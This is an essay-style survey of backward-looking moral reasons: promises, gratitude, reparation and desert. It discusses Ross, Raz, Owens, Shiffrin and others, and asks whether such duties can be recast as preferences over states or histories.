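# Backward-looking moral reasons: promises, gratitude, reparation and desert, and whether they can be rewritten as preferences over states

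## What makes a reason backward-looking

A backward-looking moral reason is a reason to act that rests on something that has already happened, such as a promise you made, help you received, or harm you did. A forward-looking reason rests on what the act will bring about, as when you call a doctor to stop someone's bleeding. Philosophers disagree about whether backward-looking reasons are a separate part of morality. Some hold that a good enough ranking of possible outcomes would fully account for them, while others hold that any such ranking leaves out what made the act right.

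The envelope case isolates the difference. You hold an envelope of money that you cannot split. Ana and Ben would gain equally from it, and the effects on everybody else are the same whoever gets it. With nothing favouring either of them, you might as well toss a coin. But any one of four facts about the past would seem to give you a reason to choose Ana: you promised her the envelope last spring; she once sat up with you for three nights when you were ill; you smashed her bicycle years ago out of spite and never made it good; or she spent a week clearing a flooded hall while Ben, who could have helped, stayed at home, and the envelope is the only reward available. If Ana and Ben swapped places in that past, the reason would favour Ben, although the present and the future would be the same.

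The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross gave an earlier version of the promise case. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he imagined that he could do equal amounts of good by keeping a promise or by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, and wrote that he "should not hesitate" to regard keeping the promise as his duty. He observed that someone who keeps a promise because it seems right thinks "much more of the past than of the future".

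Wenar (2006), in *Reparations for the Future*, classifies justifications by their deepest reasons. Backward-looking justifications rest on reasons for making the present match the past, and forward-looking ones rest only on reasons for making the world better from now on. A forward-looking justification can still mention the past. Crash survivors planning their way out of a desert have to allow for the captain's broken leg, but they care about this past fact only because it affects what will work. Similarly, if you chose Ana over Ben because she has always spent money more wisely, you would be using her past as evidence about her future.

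A backward-looking reason is also different from a duty owed to a particular person, which philosophers call a directed duty. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* (Jonker 2020) gives the example of promising Stephanie to help her move house. If you fail to turn up, you do wrong, and you also wrong Stephanie. But you would also wrong her by burning down her house, even if you had no history with her. The two features overlap in the envelope case, because if you break your promise to Ana, she has a complaint against you that Ben would not have if you disappointed him.

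### States, histories and preferences

A state is how things are at one moment. It contains information about the past only through traces that remain, such as a signed note or a memory. A history is the whole sequence of states and acts up to and including a given moment. A preference here is a ranking of one thing above another, whether or not any feeling goes with it.

In the envelope case, call the present state *s*. Two histories lead to *s*. In the first you promised Ana the envelope, and in the second you promised it to Ben. From *s* you can bring about state *a*, in which Ana has the envelope, or state *b*, in which Ben has it. If your preferences range only over states, you must rank *a* and *b* the same way in both histories. If you prefer *a*, you will break your promise to Ben in the second history. If you prefer *b*, you will break your promise to Ana in the first. If you are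 indifferent, you have no reason to keep either promise. Preferences over histories avoid this problem because you can rank "promised Ana, gave to Ana" above "promised Ana, gave to Ben" and also rank "promised Ben, gave to Ben" above "promised Ben, gave to Ana".

The argument needs the state to be exactly the same after both histories, which is a demanding condition because real promises leave traces. If Ana is waiting for the envelope and Ben is not, the two states differ, and a preference over states can rank one above the other. The strict version of the case removes even your own memory of what you said. It is still coherent to say that you ought to pay one of them rather than the other, but you could not tell which one.

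### Ross's list

Ross listed what he took to be the main kinds of moral claim, "without claiming completeness or finality", and called them prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is a moral claim that decides what you should do unless a weightier one opposes it. Ross apologised for the phrase because it suggests a mere appearance of duty, and he meant something objective. Many philosophers now prefer "pro tanto duty". Ross compared these duties to forces such as gravity. Each force gives a body a tendency to move a certain way, but its actual movement depends on all the forces together. If you could prevent a serious accident by breaking a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, you should break it, but the promise still gave you a reason to go.

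| Duty | What it rests on | In the envelope case |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Your own earlier promise, spoken or implied | You promised Ana the envelope |
| Reparation | Your own earlier wrongful act | You smashed Ana's bicycle |
| Gratitude | Services that other people did for you | Ana nursed you |
| Justice | An actual or possible mismatch between people's happiness and their merit | Ana earned it, with the complication below |
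| Beneficence | The fact that you can improve the condition of others | Equal for Ana and Ben |
| Self-improvement | The fact that you can improve yourself | No bearing |
| Non-maleficence | The fact that an act would injure others | No bearing |

Duties of fidelity and reparation rest on your own past acts, and duties of gratitude on somebody else's. Ross also grouped the three by whether the past act was meant to create an obligation. People make promises in order to bind themselves, but nobody injures a neighbour or accepts a favour in order to acquire a duty, so reparation and gratitude arise, in his word, "incidentally". In this grouping he describes gratitude as arising from the *acceptance* of benefits, which is an act of the person who now owes something. The difference matters for anyone who has received a kindness without asking for it or being able to refuse, because they may not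 have accepted it.

Merit fits least well among the backward-looking reasons. Ross's duty of justice is a duty to distribute happiness in proportion to virtue. He regarded that proportion as good in itself and owed to everyone alike, and he placed justice with beneficence under the general principle that we should produce as much good as possible. Virtue is also a trait that a person has now. If Ana deserves the envelope because she is the better person, a full description of the present state would include that fact, but it might not include the week she spent in the flooded hall. Ross bases desert on virtue, while the envelope case bases it on what Ana did that week.

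Critics may object that no principle unifies such a list. Ross replied that his opponents drew up their lists of good things by the same method, reflection on what we really think, and that it is worse for a theory to be false than untidy. He also expected the claims to combine in practice. In his account, the duty to obey the law rests partly on gratitude for what one's country has provided, partly on an implied promise, and partly on the good that laws do.

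### Outcomes and consequentialism

Ross was attacking G. E. Moore's theory that right actions are those that produce more good than any other action the agent could take. This is a form of consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no available act has a better outcome. Utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, ranks outcomes by the total balance of pleasure over pain.

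An outcome is whatever a theory ranks when it compares acts, and writers differ over how much it includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the view so that rightness depends on an act's consequences rather than on anything that happens before the act. The intuition is that we cannot change the past, so there is no use worrying about it. A past promise then matters only indirectly, for example because breaking it will upset people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the act itself as well as everything it causes. The widest usage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes as now standard, counts everything that would be the case if you performed the act. That includes last spring's promise to Ana and the fact that this act keeps it.

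On the widest usage, an outcome includes a whole history, so consequentialism can take the past into account. Philosophers had usually assumed that it could not. Vallentyne (1988), in *Teleology, consequentialism, and the past*, argued that theories which judge acts by the goodness of their outcomes can be "past-regarding", meaning that what is permissible can depend on earlier promises and wrongs, although classical utilitarianism is not past-regarding.

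The choice of usage can change how a theory is classified. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) separate the options an agent can choose from the context of the choice, which can include past history. One theory they discuss gives each person an entitlement, perhaps through effort or desert, and favours whichever distribution satisfies the most entitlements. Suppose the envelope is worth 10 units of welfare, and Ana, who earned it, is entitled to 10 and Ben to 0. Giving it to Ana satisfies both entitlements, since Ben is due nothing, while giving it to Ben satisfies only his. Total welfare is 10 either way, so a utilitarian has no preference. Dietrich and List classify the entitlement theory as non-consequentialist because whether a distribution satisfies it depends on the context as well as on the distribution. A writer who counted the entitlements as part of the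 outcome could classify the same theory as consequentialist.

### Three senses of "rewrite"

The question of whether backward-looking reasons can be rewritten as preferences has three possible meanings, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different questions.

The weakest sense of rewriting is representation, in which the new theory gives the same verdicts as the original. For example, one view holds that acts are right when they accord with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentializing shows that you can rank any outcome in which the agent breaks no commandment above any in which the agent breaks one, and then tell the agent to bring about the highest-ranked outcome available. The new theory forbids lying and murder, as the old one did. Building a consequentialist version of a rival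 theory in this way is called consequentializing.

A reduction must also explain the verdicts correctly. Two people may agree that the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure, but one thinks it is right because its outcome is best, while the other thinks it is right because God, being good, wills it. If both became convinced that God wills cruelty, only the second would have to conclude that cruelty is right. In the envelope case, a reduction would have to show that you should pay Ana *because* the outcome in which you do so ranks higher. Someone who thinks it ranks higher only because you promised can accept the representation and still reject the reduction.

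An implementation is a rule that an agent, or somebody scoring the agent's conduct, can apply with the information available. Suppose you fall ill and ask a neighbour to hand over the envelope, without telling him about the promise. "Give it to the person to whom the owner promised it" is a correct rule, but he cannot use it because he doesn't know who that person is. Most consequentialists likewise offer their principle as a standard of what makes acts right, and do not expect people to calculate with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where total return is the measure of a good investment but the best way to choose one may be to buy an index fund.

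A theory can be represented in consequentialist terms without being reduced to consequentialism. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes his own non-consequentialist theory for what he calls purely instrumental reasons. He wants to apply the mathematics of decision under uncertainty to it, which requires a faithful representation but no reduction. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, likewise separates whether we can consequentialize a theory from whether we should, and considers the second question more important.

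### The competing views

Ross held that the backward-looking duties are basic. When he asked what made him sure of a duty, he sometimes found that it was a promise and sometimes a wrong he had done. Neither ground seemed to him reducible to the other, and he saw no reason to assume in advance that a reduction must exist. Lovett and Riedener (2024) still defend the everyday judgement behind this view, writing that if you promise to collect a friend from the airport you should do it, even if you could do more good by working for an effective charity instead.

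Other philosophers accept the duties and try to explain what grounds them. Promises have the largest literature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sorts the theories into four families. According to normative power theories, people can bind themselves directly by promising, usually because having such a power serves some human interest. Conventionalists derive the obligation from the social practice of promising, expectation theorists from the expectations a promise creates in its recipient, and joint commitment theorists from a commitment the two parties share. Several of these theories raise doubts about the strict envelope case, which holds everybody's present expectations fixed.

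Consequentializers who want more than a representation rank outcomes and count the past promise, kindness or wrong as part of the outcome. Hurley's *Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* rejects this approach, along with the accounts of value, reasons and action that make it seem compulsory.

Wenar doubts that backward-looking considerations add any weight to many claims for reparation, especially those of people born long after the original injustice. His doubt does not extend to the case in which you smashed Ana's bicycle. That case falls under a limited principle of repair that he accepts, and that he thinks either backward-looking or forward-looking reasons could support.

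## Promises as reasons in their own right

In the envelope case, keeping your promise to Ana does exactly as much good as breaking it. Most utilitarians can accept a tie, because their theory permits either act when the results are equally good. Ross therefore also considered cases in which breaking the promise would do slightly more good.

### Ross's argument

Suppose you have promised A a benefit worth 1,000 units of good. You could instead do 1,001 units of good for B, to whom you have promised nothing, and the two acts would have equally good consequences for everybody else. If the right act is the one that does the most good, you have to break the promise. Ross doubted that anyone who thought about it would find this self-evident. He thought that only a much greater difference would justify breaking the promise, and that someone who broke it for one extra unit would be taking "our duty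 as makers of promises too lightly". He did not think anyone could measure good this precisely. He assumed only that it comes in definite amounts, so one act can do slightly more good than another whether or not we can tell.

In another version, A receives the benefit either way. You promised A a service worth 1,000 units, but you could instead do A a different service worth 1,001. Ross thought you should still do what you promised. This rules out one possible explanation of the first case, that you were reluctant to take something from A to give it to B. If Ross is right, you owe A the particular service you promised, and doing A slightly more good in another way does not meet that obligation.

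Utilitarians replied that the first case never arises, because keeping a promise strengthens people's general confidence in promises and breaking one weakens it. If strengthening that confidence adds *x* units of good and weakening it subtracts *y*, keeping the promise produces 1,000 + *x* units and breaking it produces 1,001 − *y*. If *x* is 20 and *y* is 30, keeping the promise produces 1,020 units and breaking it produces 971.

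Ross answered that some larger gain from breaking the promise must exceed *x* and *y* together. Suppose breaking it does 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z* units of immediate good, where *z* is any positive amount, however small. Subtracting *y* for the damage to confidence leaves 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is more than the 1,000 + *x* from keeping it. With the same numbers and *z* at 1, breaking the promise produces 1,021 units of good and keeping it produces 1,020.

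| | Keep the promise | Break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Counting effects on confidence | 1,000 + *x* | 1,001 − *y* |
| Ross's revised case | 1,000 + *x* | 1,000 + *x* + *z* |

The utilitarian reply changes how much good breaking a promise must do before you should break it. But one unit beyond that amount is enough, so Ross's question about the single extra unit still applies.

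He also suspected that utilitarians exaggerate *x* and *y*. W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, a utilitarian critic, objected that if people came to approve of breaking promises, commercial credit would be dead within six months. Ross replied in *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises* (1939), a chapter of his later book *Foundations of Ethics*. He agreed that general approval would be disastrous, but argued that a utilitarian has to judge a particular breach by its own likely effects, and one breach rarely leads to general approval. It may even strengthen opposition to such breaches. Ross thought that Germany's violation of Belgian neutrality in 1914 had strengthened impartial observers' belief that countries should observe treaties. A utilitarian can still appeal to the effects of general approval by judging rules instead of single acts, but that is a different theory.

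To remove *x* and *y*, Ross imagined two men dying alone together. One has made the other a promise that he can still keep before he dies. Nobody will learn whether he kept it, so his choice can't affect general confidence. Ross thought that anyone who believed that this cancelled the duty had not reflected on what a promise is.

### Promises to the dying

The 1939 chapter gives a fuller case. A, who is dying, hands over his property to B because B promises to pass it to C. The arrangement is private, and C knows nothing about it. B believes that the dead know nothing of what happens to the living. After A's death, B comes to think that a fourth person, D, would make better use of the property.

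Ross considered the reasons a utilitarian might give B for keeping his word. A can no longer be disappointed, and neither can C, who wasn't expecting anything. The public's confidence in promises won't suffer from a breach that nobody hears about. B might worry that he will weaken his own habit of keeping promises. Ross replied that if the right thing is always to do the most good, B would harm his character more by passing up a chance to do more good. A utilitarian should therefore tell B to give the property to D, or to keep it if B could use it best himself. Ross thought that honest people would call this "an outrageous breach of trust".

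One response, suggested by the philosopher Páll Árdal, is that deathbed promises are too unusual to teach us much about ordinary ones. He added that there are utilitarian reasons for keeping them, since people die happier if they know that others generally keep such promises. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, finds this utilitarian defence inadequate because it doesn't cover promises that nobody will ever know about, since breaking one of those won't make anyone else's last hours less happy.

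Pickard-Cambridge also appealed to the disappointment of the person who was counting on you. To test this, Ross described a case with a disappointment and no promise. A foreigner who claims to understand English perfectly misunderstands an idiom and thinks you have promised to do something, so he will be as disappointed as if you had. You might do it out of kindness, but you wouldn't think that you had bound yourself to do it. In the property case, by contrast, B has a duty although there is nobody to disappoint. A later section discusses more careful theories based on expectations, which require more than disappointment.

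### What a promise creates

When you make a promise, Ross wrote, you put yourself "in a new relation to one person in particular". In the envelope case, Ana gets a claim on you that Ben does not have. As Liberman explains, many non-consequentialists describe this claim as a right to decide whether you will do what you promised. Breaking the promise violates that right. On a simple consequentialist account, any wrong in breaking it does not depend on what you owe Ana in particular.

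Because the claim belongs to Ana, she can give it up. If she tells you to let Ben have the envelope, your duty to give it to her ends, although it is still true that you promised. So the duty depends on what Ana has said since the promise as well as on the promise itself.

Philosophers disagree about how much is up to Ana. For Ross, keeping a promise is essentially a matter of not letting down someone who trusted you to do something he or she wants. The duty therefore ends if you become convinced that the promisee no longer wants it, even if nobody has told you so. Likewise, a promise to a dead man lapses if you are convinced that, were he alive and aware of the circumstances, he would no longer want you to keep it. Ross pointed out that a utilitarian can't consistently use this test, because it depends on what the dead man would want, not on anything likely to happen.

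Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, puts more weight on the promisee's decision. Suppose you promise someone a lift home and then learn that she is out of shape and could do with the walk. If you had only told her that you intended to drive her, you might now reasonably change your mind. After promising, you have to drive her if she asks, whether her reasons are good or bad. Ross would agree that you can't cancel a promise merely because keeping it would be bad for the promisee, although he thought that a great enough harm could outweigh the promise. Owens and Ross still disagree about whether your own conclusions about what she wants can release you. This matters mainly when you can't ask her.

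You may also owe something after breaking a promise. Ross noticed that even when we rightly break one to relieve someone's distress, we feel compunction and think we should make it up to the promisee somehow. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind try to work out what we owe after breaking a promise. Melody promises Lynn to be faithful, has a long affair and ruins the relationship. She owes Lynn an apology and perhaps some reparation, but she doesn't have to stay celibate after they separate. Nathan promises his children that he will give up tobacco and then smokes a few cigarettes at a party. He owes them an apology too, but he also has to stop smoking.

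Riedener and Schwind explain the difference by what they call the point of a promise. When you promise to do something, you communicate, usually implicitly, a reason to do it for the other person's sake. The point of Melody's promise was a relationship of trust that no longer exists, so nothing she could do now would serve it. The point of Nathan's was his health, and not smoking will still protect it. Likewise, if you gave Ana's envelope to Ben, and the point of your promise was to help Ana with her rent, you should look for another way to do that. A utilitarian may also tell you to apologise or to help, but only if you couldn't do more good elsewhere. On Ross's view, Ana still has a claim on you that other people who need help with their rent don't have.

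### Creating a duty by deciding to

A promise seems to create a duty simply because you intend it to. If you damage someone's fence, you acquire a duty to repair it, but you have also changed the fence, whereas when you promise to repaint it you have only said something. David Hume, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called this "one of the most mysterious and incomprehensible operations that can possibly be imagined". He compared it to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ when a priest consecrates them.

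Philosophers who accept that promising works this way call it a normative power. Joseph Raz defines a normative power as an ability to change duties, rights or statuses by acts intended to change them, and one that people have because it is valuable that they do. On this view, you decide which duty to take on, and your decision creates that duty because it is valuable to be able to make such decisions. Raz, Owens and Seana Shiffrin give different accounts of that value.

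Raz thought that the power to promise gives us more control over our lives, because committing ourselves to other people lets us cooperate and form relationships that depend on trust. On his view, which Faggion (2025) defends and revises in *Promises as protected reasons*, a promise gives you a reason to do what you promised, together with a second reason not to act on some of the considerations against it. Raz called this combination a protected reason. If you have promised to help a friend move house on Saturday and then feel like staying in bed, you should disregard the comfort of your bed rather than weigh it against the promise.

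This differs from Ross's comparison with physical forces, in which every consideration pulls with some strength. But Raz did not think a promise excludes everything. In his example, Colin promises his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when making decisions about the boy's education. The promise can exclude Colin's wish to give up his job and write a book, but it can't exclude other people's rights, so he may not kidnap someone to pay the school fees. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (2016), Owens gives the example of suffering a moderately serious injury just before a holiday you have promised to take with a friend. You should consider your health, and if it justifies staying at home, you do not wrong your friend by doing so.

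Owens argues that the value of promising can't lie only in telling people what we are going to do, because a prediction can do that without creating the same duty. Suppose a friend will enjoy a party only if you stay away. You tell her you will be in bed for the next 48 hours because your doctor says a vaccine you have just had will make you ill. This may reassure her more than a promise would. But if the doctor turns out to be wrong, you are free to go to the party, though you may have to warn her first. You would not be free if you had promised to stay away.

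You can also say that you have firmly decided to do something and add that you are not promising. The other person then has good grounds for relying on you, but you remain free to change your mind. Owens concludes that promising serves what he calls an authority interest. People often want the right to decide what someone else will do, both for its own sake and because it is useful. According to Faggion, Raz objected that promisees have very limited control, since they can only reject a promise or release the promisor, and he doubted that morality should protect a desire for authority as such.

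In *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, Shiffrin (2007) answers Hume's worry by saying she doesn't know exactly what is supposed to be puzzling. When you consent to a medical examination, you change what the doctor may do to you simply by communicating your decision, and you take on a duty not to complain that the doctor touched you. Few people find this mysterious. We think a right over your own body would be worth much less if you could never let anyone near it.

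Shiffrin argues that we need the power to promise for a similar reason. Imagine two friends, A and B, thinking of moving to the same city. The move is worthwhile for A only if B comes too, and B has other attractive options. If B can say only "I intend to come", A has to prepare for the move and hope that B doesn't change his mind. A could give up the plan to avoid being hurt, offer B favours, make B's alternatives less pleasant, or keep arguing. None of these is good for a friendship between equals, especially if it goes on for long. By promising, B gives A the right to decide whether B will come, and they can stop talking about it. Shiffrin concludes that people can't have morally decent close relationships without the power to promise.

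Shiffrin acknowledges one weakness in the comparison with consent. Consent mainly gives somebody else permission, usually for the present, whereas a promise mainly burdens you, usually in the future. But if a promise transfers your right to decide, both acts give away something that was already yours. The duty then comes from the freedom you gave up rather than from nothing. An opponent could say that Shiffrin has shown only that we should set up a practice of promising. She answers that anyone who accepts a duty to set one up, for her reasons, has already conceded most of what she wanted to prove.

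### Promises that do nobody any good

If the duty comes from exercising a power, it might exist even when keeping the promise would do nobody any good. Owens calls breaking such a promise a bare wronging, which wrongs someone without harming anyone's other interests. In Raz's example, a young man promises his father never to smoke. The father doesn't mind whether his son smokes, and accepts the promise only to strengthen his son's resolve. Later the son wants to smoke, and the father refuses to release him, simply because he has the right to refuse. If promises create duties whatever else is the case, the son still has to keep his.

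A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Owens's 2012 book *Shaping the Normative Landscape* illustrates the idea with T. M. Scanlon's case of the "profligate pal". The pal borrows money and promises to repay it, but the lender doesn't believe he ever will. Even if the lender is also indifferent to repayment, or would be better off without it, the pal could still sensibly repay the money because he promised to, and perhaps for no other reason.

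Shiffrin uses the same case to argue that a promise can bind you even if nobody believes you will keep it. Otherwise, people known for breaking their word could not make binding promises, and so could never show that they had changed.

Riedener and Schwind deny that there are any bare wrongings. Leo promises Karen his model of HMS Beagle because she collects model ships. She then loses all interest in them, and would leave the model to gather dust in her attic. If she demands it on a mere whim, Riedener and Schwind think Leo can ignore her. They go further with Yuri, who says "I promise you I'll count the blades of grass in my garden" when he and his listener both know there is no reason to count them. They think he has not made a promise at all.

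The disagreement depends partly on how a promise adds to the reasons you already had. Ross suggested treating a promised benefit as *n* times as binding as the same benefit without a promise, where *n* is always more than 1, and much more when the promise is very explicit. If *n* is 2, you should keep a promise worth 1,000 units unless you could do more than 2,000 units of good by breaking it. Even if *n* is only 1.1, the promise in Ross's original case counts for 1,100, against 1,001 for breaking it. But if the thing you promised is worth nothing to the promisee, multiplying by *n* still gives nothing. Taken literally, Ross's formula would therefore release the smoker and Yuri from their promises.

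Riedener and Schwind also think that promises multiply the strength of existing reasons. They compare promising to pass on somebody's regards with promising an imprisoned friend that you will look after her daughter. If every promise added the same fixed amount, these two would strengthen your reasons equally. But the second seems to change what you ought to do far more than the first.

I find nothing in this that threatens Ross's main argument.

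The multiplier exists only because of your past action, so a promise still makes a difference that the results of keeping it can't explain. The two sides are also closer than the examples suggest, because Riedener and Schwind count a harmless wish as a reason. If the lender wants the money back only because the pal gave his word, that may be enough to give the promise a point.

### Whether our judgements can settle it

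Ross's argument depends on our agreeing with him about particular cases, and some philosophers doubt that we can judge them. Liberman quotes Thomas Carson, who could not think of a real case in which one act would produce exactly 1,000 units of good and another exactly 1,001. Alastair Norcross points out that if breaking a promise would do only slightly more good than keeping it, it is hard to be sure that it would do more good at all. If it would do much more good, many people who are not consequentialists would break the promise too. It is therefore hard to describe a detailed case in which breaking a promise would clearly do more good but would also clearly be wrong.

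The deathbed case partly avoids this difficulty because it involves no fine measurement. Norcross has a similar case in which John promises his dying grandfather that he will return a stolen statue to a long-abandoned temple. On the way, a merchant offers him a moderate sum for it, and selling it would do the most good. Norcross thinks that selling is right, and that we hesitate because a person properly committed to keeping promises would find it hard to sell. He thinks we mistake a judgement about John's character for one about his act. Norcross also suggests that John's firm habit of keeping promises may do more good in the long run than a weaker habit that would have let him sell the statue. Liberman accepts that this second explanation may be true of some cases but doubts that it is true of all.

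Liberman offers a more ordinary example. Two strangers, Alyssa and Brendan, are stuck on a grounded plane, and Alyssa promises Brendan that she will write a one-star review of the airline. He will never check, the review won't affect the airline, and writing it will take her a few irritating minutes. Liberman thinks that Alyssa has at least a weak duty to write it, but admits that our reactions may be unclear when so little is at stake.

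Ross defended his reliance on "what we really think" by comparing moral convictions to sense perceptions. A scientist rejects some perceptions as illusions, but only because they conflict with more accurate ones. In the same way, he thought, we should give up a moral conviction only when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, replied that cases like Ross's can't persuade anyone who is more confident of the utilitarian principle than of ordinary moral convictions. Liberman points out that, likewise, a critic of utilitarianism has no reason to give up a firm judgement for a principle he or she never found convincing.

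How much this matters depends on what Ross was trying to prove. Liberman reads the 1,000 and 1,001 case as an attack on the claim that utilitarianism is self-evident, not as a direct refutation of utilitarianism. That attack succeeds if thoughtful people hesitate to break the promise. Ross also wanted to show that promises bind us independently of their results, and here he relied on his own reflection, reporting that he had made "a very genuine attempt" to give up this belief and could not. This shows how deeply he held the belief, but a consequentialist who can explain why people hold it so deeply need not accept it.

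## Gratitude and the particular benefactor

A duty of gratitude arises from something another person did, sometimes without asking you, whereas you take on a duty to keep a promise by making one. In the envelope case, Ana sat up with you for three nights when you were ill, which seems to be a reason to choose her over Ben. Philosophers disagree about what a benefactor must have done to give you such a reason, and about whether gratitude is strictly a duty.

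### What the benefactor must have done

In *Commonsense morality and contact with value*, Lovett and Riedener (2024) imagine that you are walking home late at night when someone starts to harass you. A stranger, worried about you, comes over and asks if you are all right, and the harasser leaves. Lovett and Riedener think you should feel warmly towards the stranger and be ready to help if you ever find them in similar trouble.

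The result could have been the same if the stranger had acted for different reasons. Perhaps the stranger was only looking for a taxi, and the harasser left on seeing somebody come round the corner. You were lucky, but you don't seem to owe the stranger anything. Or perhaps the stranger stepped in only so that you would owe them a favour. Lovett and Riedener think you have no debt of gratitude in that case either. You get home safely in all three versions, so you have to know why the stranger acted to tell whether you should be grateful.

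Most philosophers agree that gratitude responds to goodwill and not just to a benefit. Patrick Fitzgerald disagrees, arguing that the Dalai Lama might properly be grateful to the Chinese government because its persecution gave him a chance to become more virtuous. Tony Manela, who describes this view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude*, replies that the Dalai Lama can value the chance without being grateful to people who were trying to harm him.

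Goodwill can also be enough for gratitude when there is no benefit. *Gratitude's Fitting Growth* (Telech 2026) describes a young niece who makes her uncle an inedible breakfast, and he is grateful to her for trying. The Roman philosopher Seneca, quoted in *The Moral Psychology of Gratitude* (Roberts and Telech 2019), went further and held that the benefit is only "the intention of the giver", never the gold or silver. Telech is inclined to think, though, that gratitude would be impossible if the breakfast caused severe food poisoning.

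Benefactors' motives are usually mixed, and most philosophers allow for that. Payment matters more to whether gratitude is owed. If you had hired a nurse to sit up with you for three nights, you would normally owe her nothing more once you had paid her bill. But a paid helper may deserve gratitude for something other than the work. Daniel Lyons suggests that even if you don't owe a lifeguard gratitude for saving your life, you may owe him gratitude for freely taking the job.

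Several philosophers hold that you never owe gratitude for something you had a right to, so you would owe none to a lifeguard who had a duty to save you. Segal (2025) argues against them in *Gratitude for What We Are Owed*. In Segal's example, a swimmer is struggling in a riptide, and someone trained in water rescue is close by in a small boat and can reach the swimmer without serious danger. Segal thinks the rescuer owes it to the swimmer to try, but that the swimmer should still be grateful, because some duties require us to show goodwill. According to *The Concept of Gratitude in Philosophy and Psychology*, Gulliford and Morgan found that only 1–2% of the people they surveyed thought gratitude requires the benefactor to have gone beyond duty.

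Some philosophers also hold that you owe gratitude only if the benefactor gave something up to help you. Terrance McConnell gives the counterexample of a student whose teacher makes her volunteer for a charity that she can choose herself. If she chooses yours, she gives up no more than she would have elsewhere, but you still seem to owe her some thanks. A benefactor's sacrifice may affect how much gratitude you owe rather than whether you owe any. It can also change how gratitude feels. Manela argues in *Negative Feelings of Gratitude* that when a benefactor suffers severely, a grateful person's feelings can be painful.

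A. John Simmons adds that you must have wanted the help or, if you were too ill to want anything, that you would have wanted it in a better condition. On his view, you can owe Ana gratitude for nursing you while you were delirious, even though you never accepted her help. Simmons also thinks you owe nothing if you didn't want the benefit from that particular person, as when a father who used to abuse you pays for your education. McConnell and Roslyn Weiss think you can still owe gratitude in such cases, especially if you accept the money.

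Later events can change what you owe a benefactor. If Ana kept bringing up those three nights to make you feel guilty whenever she wanted something, you would have less reason to be grateful, and perhaps none.

### Being grateful to someone and being glad of something

People also say they are grateful that it didn't rain on their wedding day. Philosophers call this propositional gratitude, because what you are grateful for is a proposition, and many of them think it is simply gladness. Gratitude *to* somebody *for* doing something is called prepositional gratitude, after the word "to". It includes wishing that person well. If someone risks her life to save yours, and you are delighted to be alive but don't care what happens to her, you are glad that she saved you but not grateful to her.

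The two can be hard to separate when a kindness turns out unexpectedly well. In Telech's main example, Tim is eleven when his aunt Ida gives him a baroque flute. He thanks her and forgets about it. At seventeen he tries it and finds he has a talent, and by his mid-thirties he is a world-famous flautist. He is now far more grateful to Ida than he was as a boy, although he doesn't think she was any kinder than he realised at the time.

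Tan's aunt gives him a flute for the same reasons. He trades it at a pawnshop for a watch, a woman compliments him on the watch, they marry, and ten years later they win millions in the lottery. Without the flute, neither man would have the life he has. Telech thinks it is fitting for Tim to become more grateful to his aunt, but that something would be amiss if Tan's gratitude grew as much. Tan can be glad she gave him the flute, and even gladder that he traded it.

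Telech's explanation is that people who give from goodwill often hope for more than they can intend. Ida couldn't have planned Tim's career, but it is the kind of thing she could have hoped for when she chose an instrument for him. Tan's marriage and lottery win have no such connection to his aunt's gift. If this is right, a gift's results can increase the gratitude you owe only if they fit what the benefactor hoped to do for you. Someone who knew only how happy the two men were, and that a flute had led to it in both cases, would miss this difference.

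### Why nobody else can take the benefactor's place

Ross thought the main fault of utilitarianism was that it ignores "the highly personal character of duty". If your only duty is to do as much good as possible, it shouldn't matter whether the good goes to your benefactor or to a stranger. He thought we are all sure that it matters a great deal.

Segal uses an example of Manela's in which a businessman is deciding where to open a new shop. The site with slightly higher profits would put a small shop nearby out of business. Its owner turns out to be the woman who heroically saved his life years ago, and she asks him not to open there. Segal thinks he owes it to her to choose the other site. Had the owner been a stranger, she would have lost just as much, but he might have been entitled to go ahead, since competing fairly is not generally wrong even when it harms people.

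In that example the stranger is equally needy. A harder question is why an equally kind stranger can't take the benefactor's place. Suppose Ben once sat up for three nights with someone else. He was as kind as Ana, and if kind people deserve good things, he deserves them as much as she does.

Lovett and Riedener answer that everyone has some reason to want good things for benevolent people, but the reason is stronger if you have been in contact with their benevolence. Contact requires that the benevolence show itself in what happens to you, not just help cause it. Salt's solubility, for example, shows itself when the salt dissolves in water. If you drink the salt water and vomit, the solubility helped cause the vomiting but doesn't show itself there. Ana's benevolence showed itself in the care you received, so you have a stronger reason to help her than to help Ben, who nursed someone else.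 The person Ben nursed has a stronger reason to help him.

This explains why the two aren't interchangeable for you, but it treats the difference as only one of strength. If Ben had been kind to enough other people, your reason to reward him could presumably outweigh your reason to help Ana. You might then be right to give him the envelope, but you would still owe Ana something you don't owe him.

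The duty is owed to Ana, and a stronger reason to help her doesn't by itself account for that. Segal tests for this by asking who could complain, as with a broken promise. If you ignored Ana when she needed you, Ben could point out that you were being ungrateful, but only Ana could complain on her own behalf.

Sometimes you can't reach your benefactor, perhaps because she has died or you never learned her name. Telech notes that people may then thank somebody else as a proxy. You are still thanking the person who helped you, so the proxy does not replace her as your benefactor.

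### Debts and gifts

People have talked about debts of gratitude for centuries. Gratitude resembles a debt in that you owe it to a particular person and can't settle it by repaying someone else. Sometimes you also literally owe money, as when someone damages her car while rushing you to hospital and you should offer to pay for the repairs.

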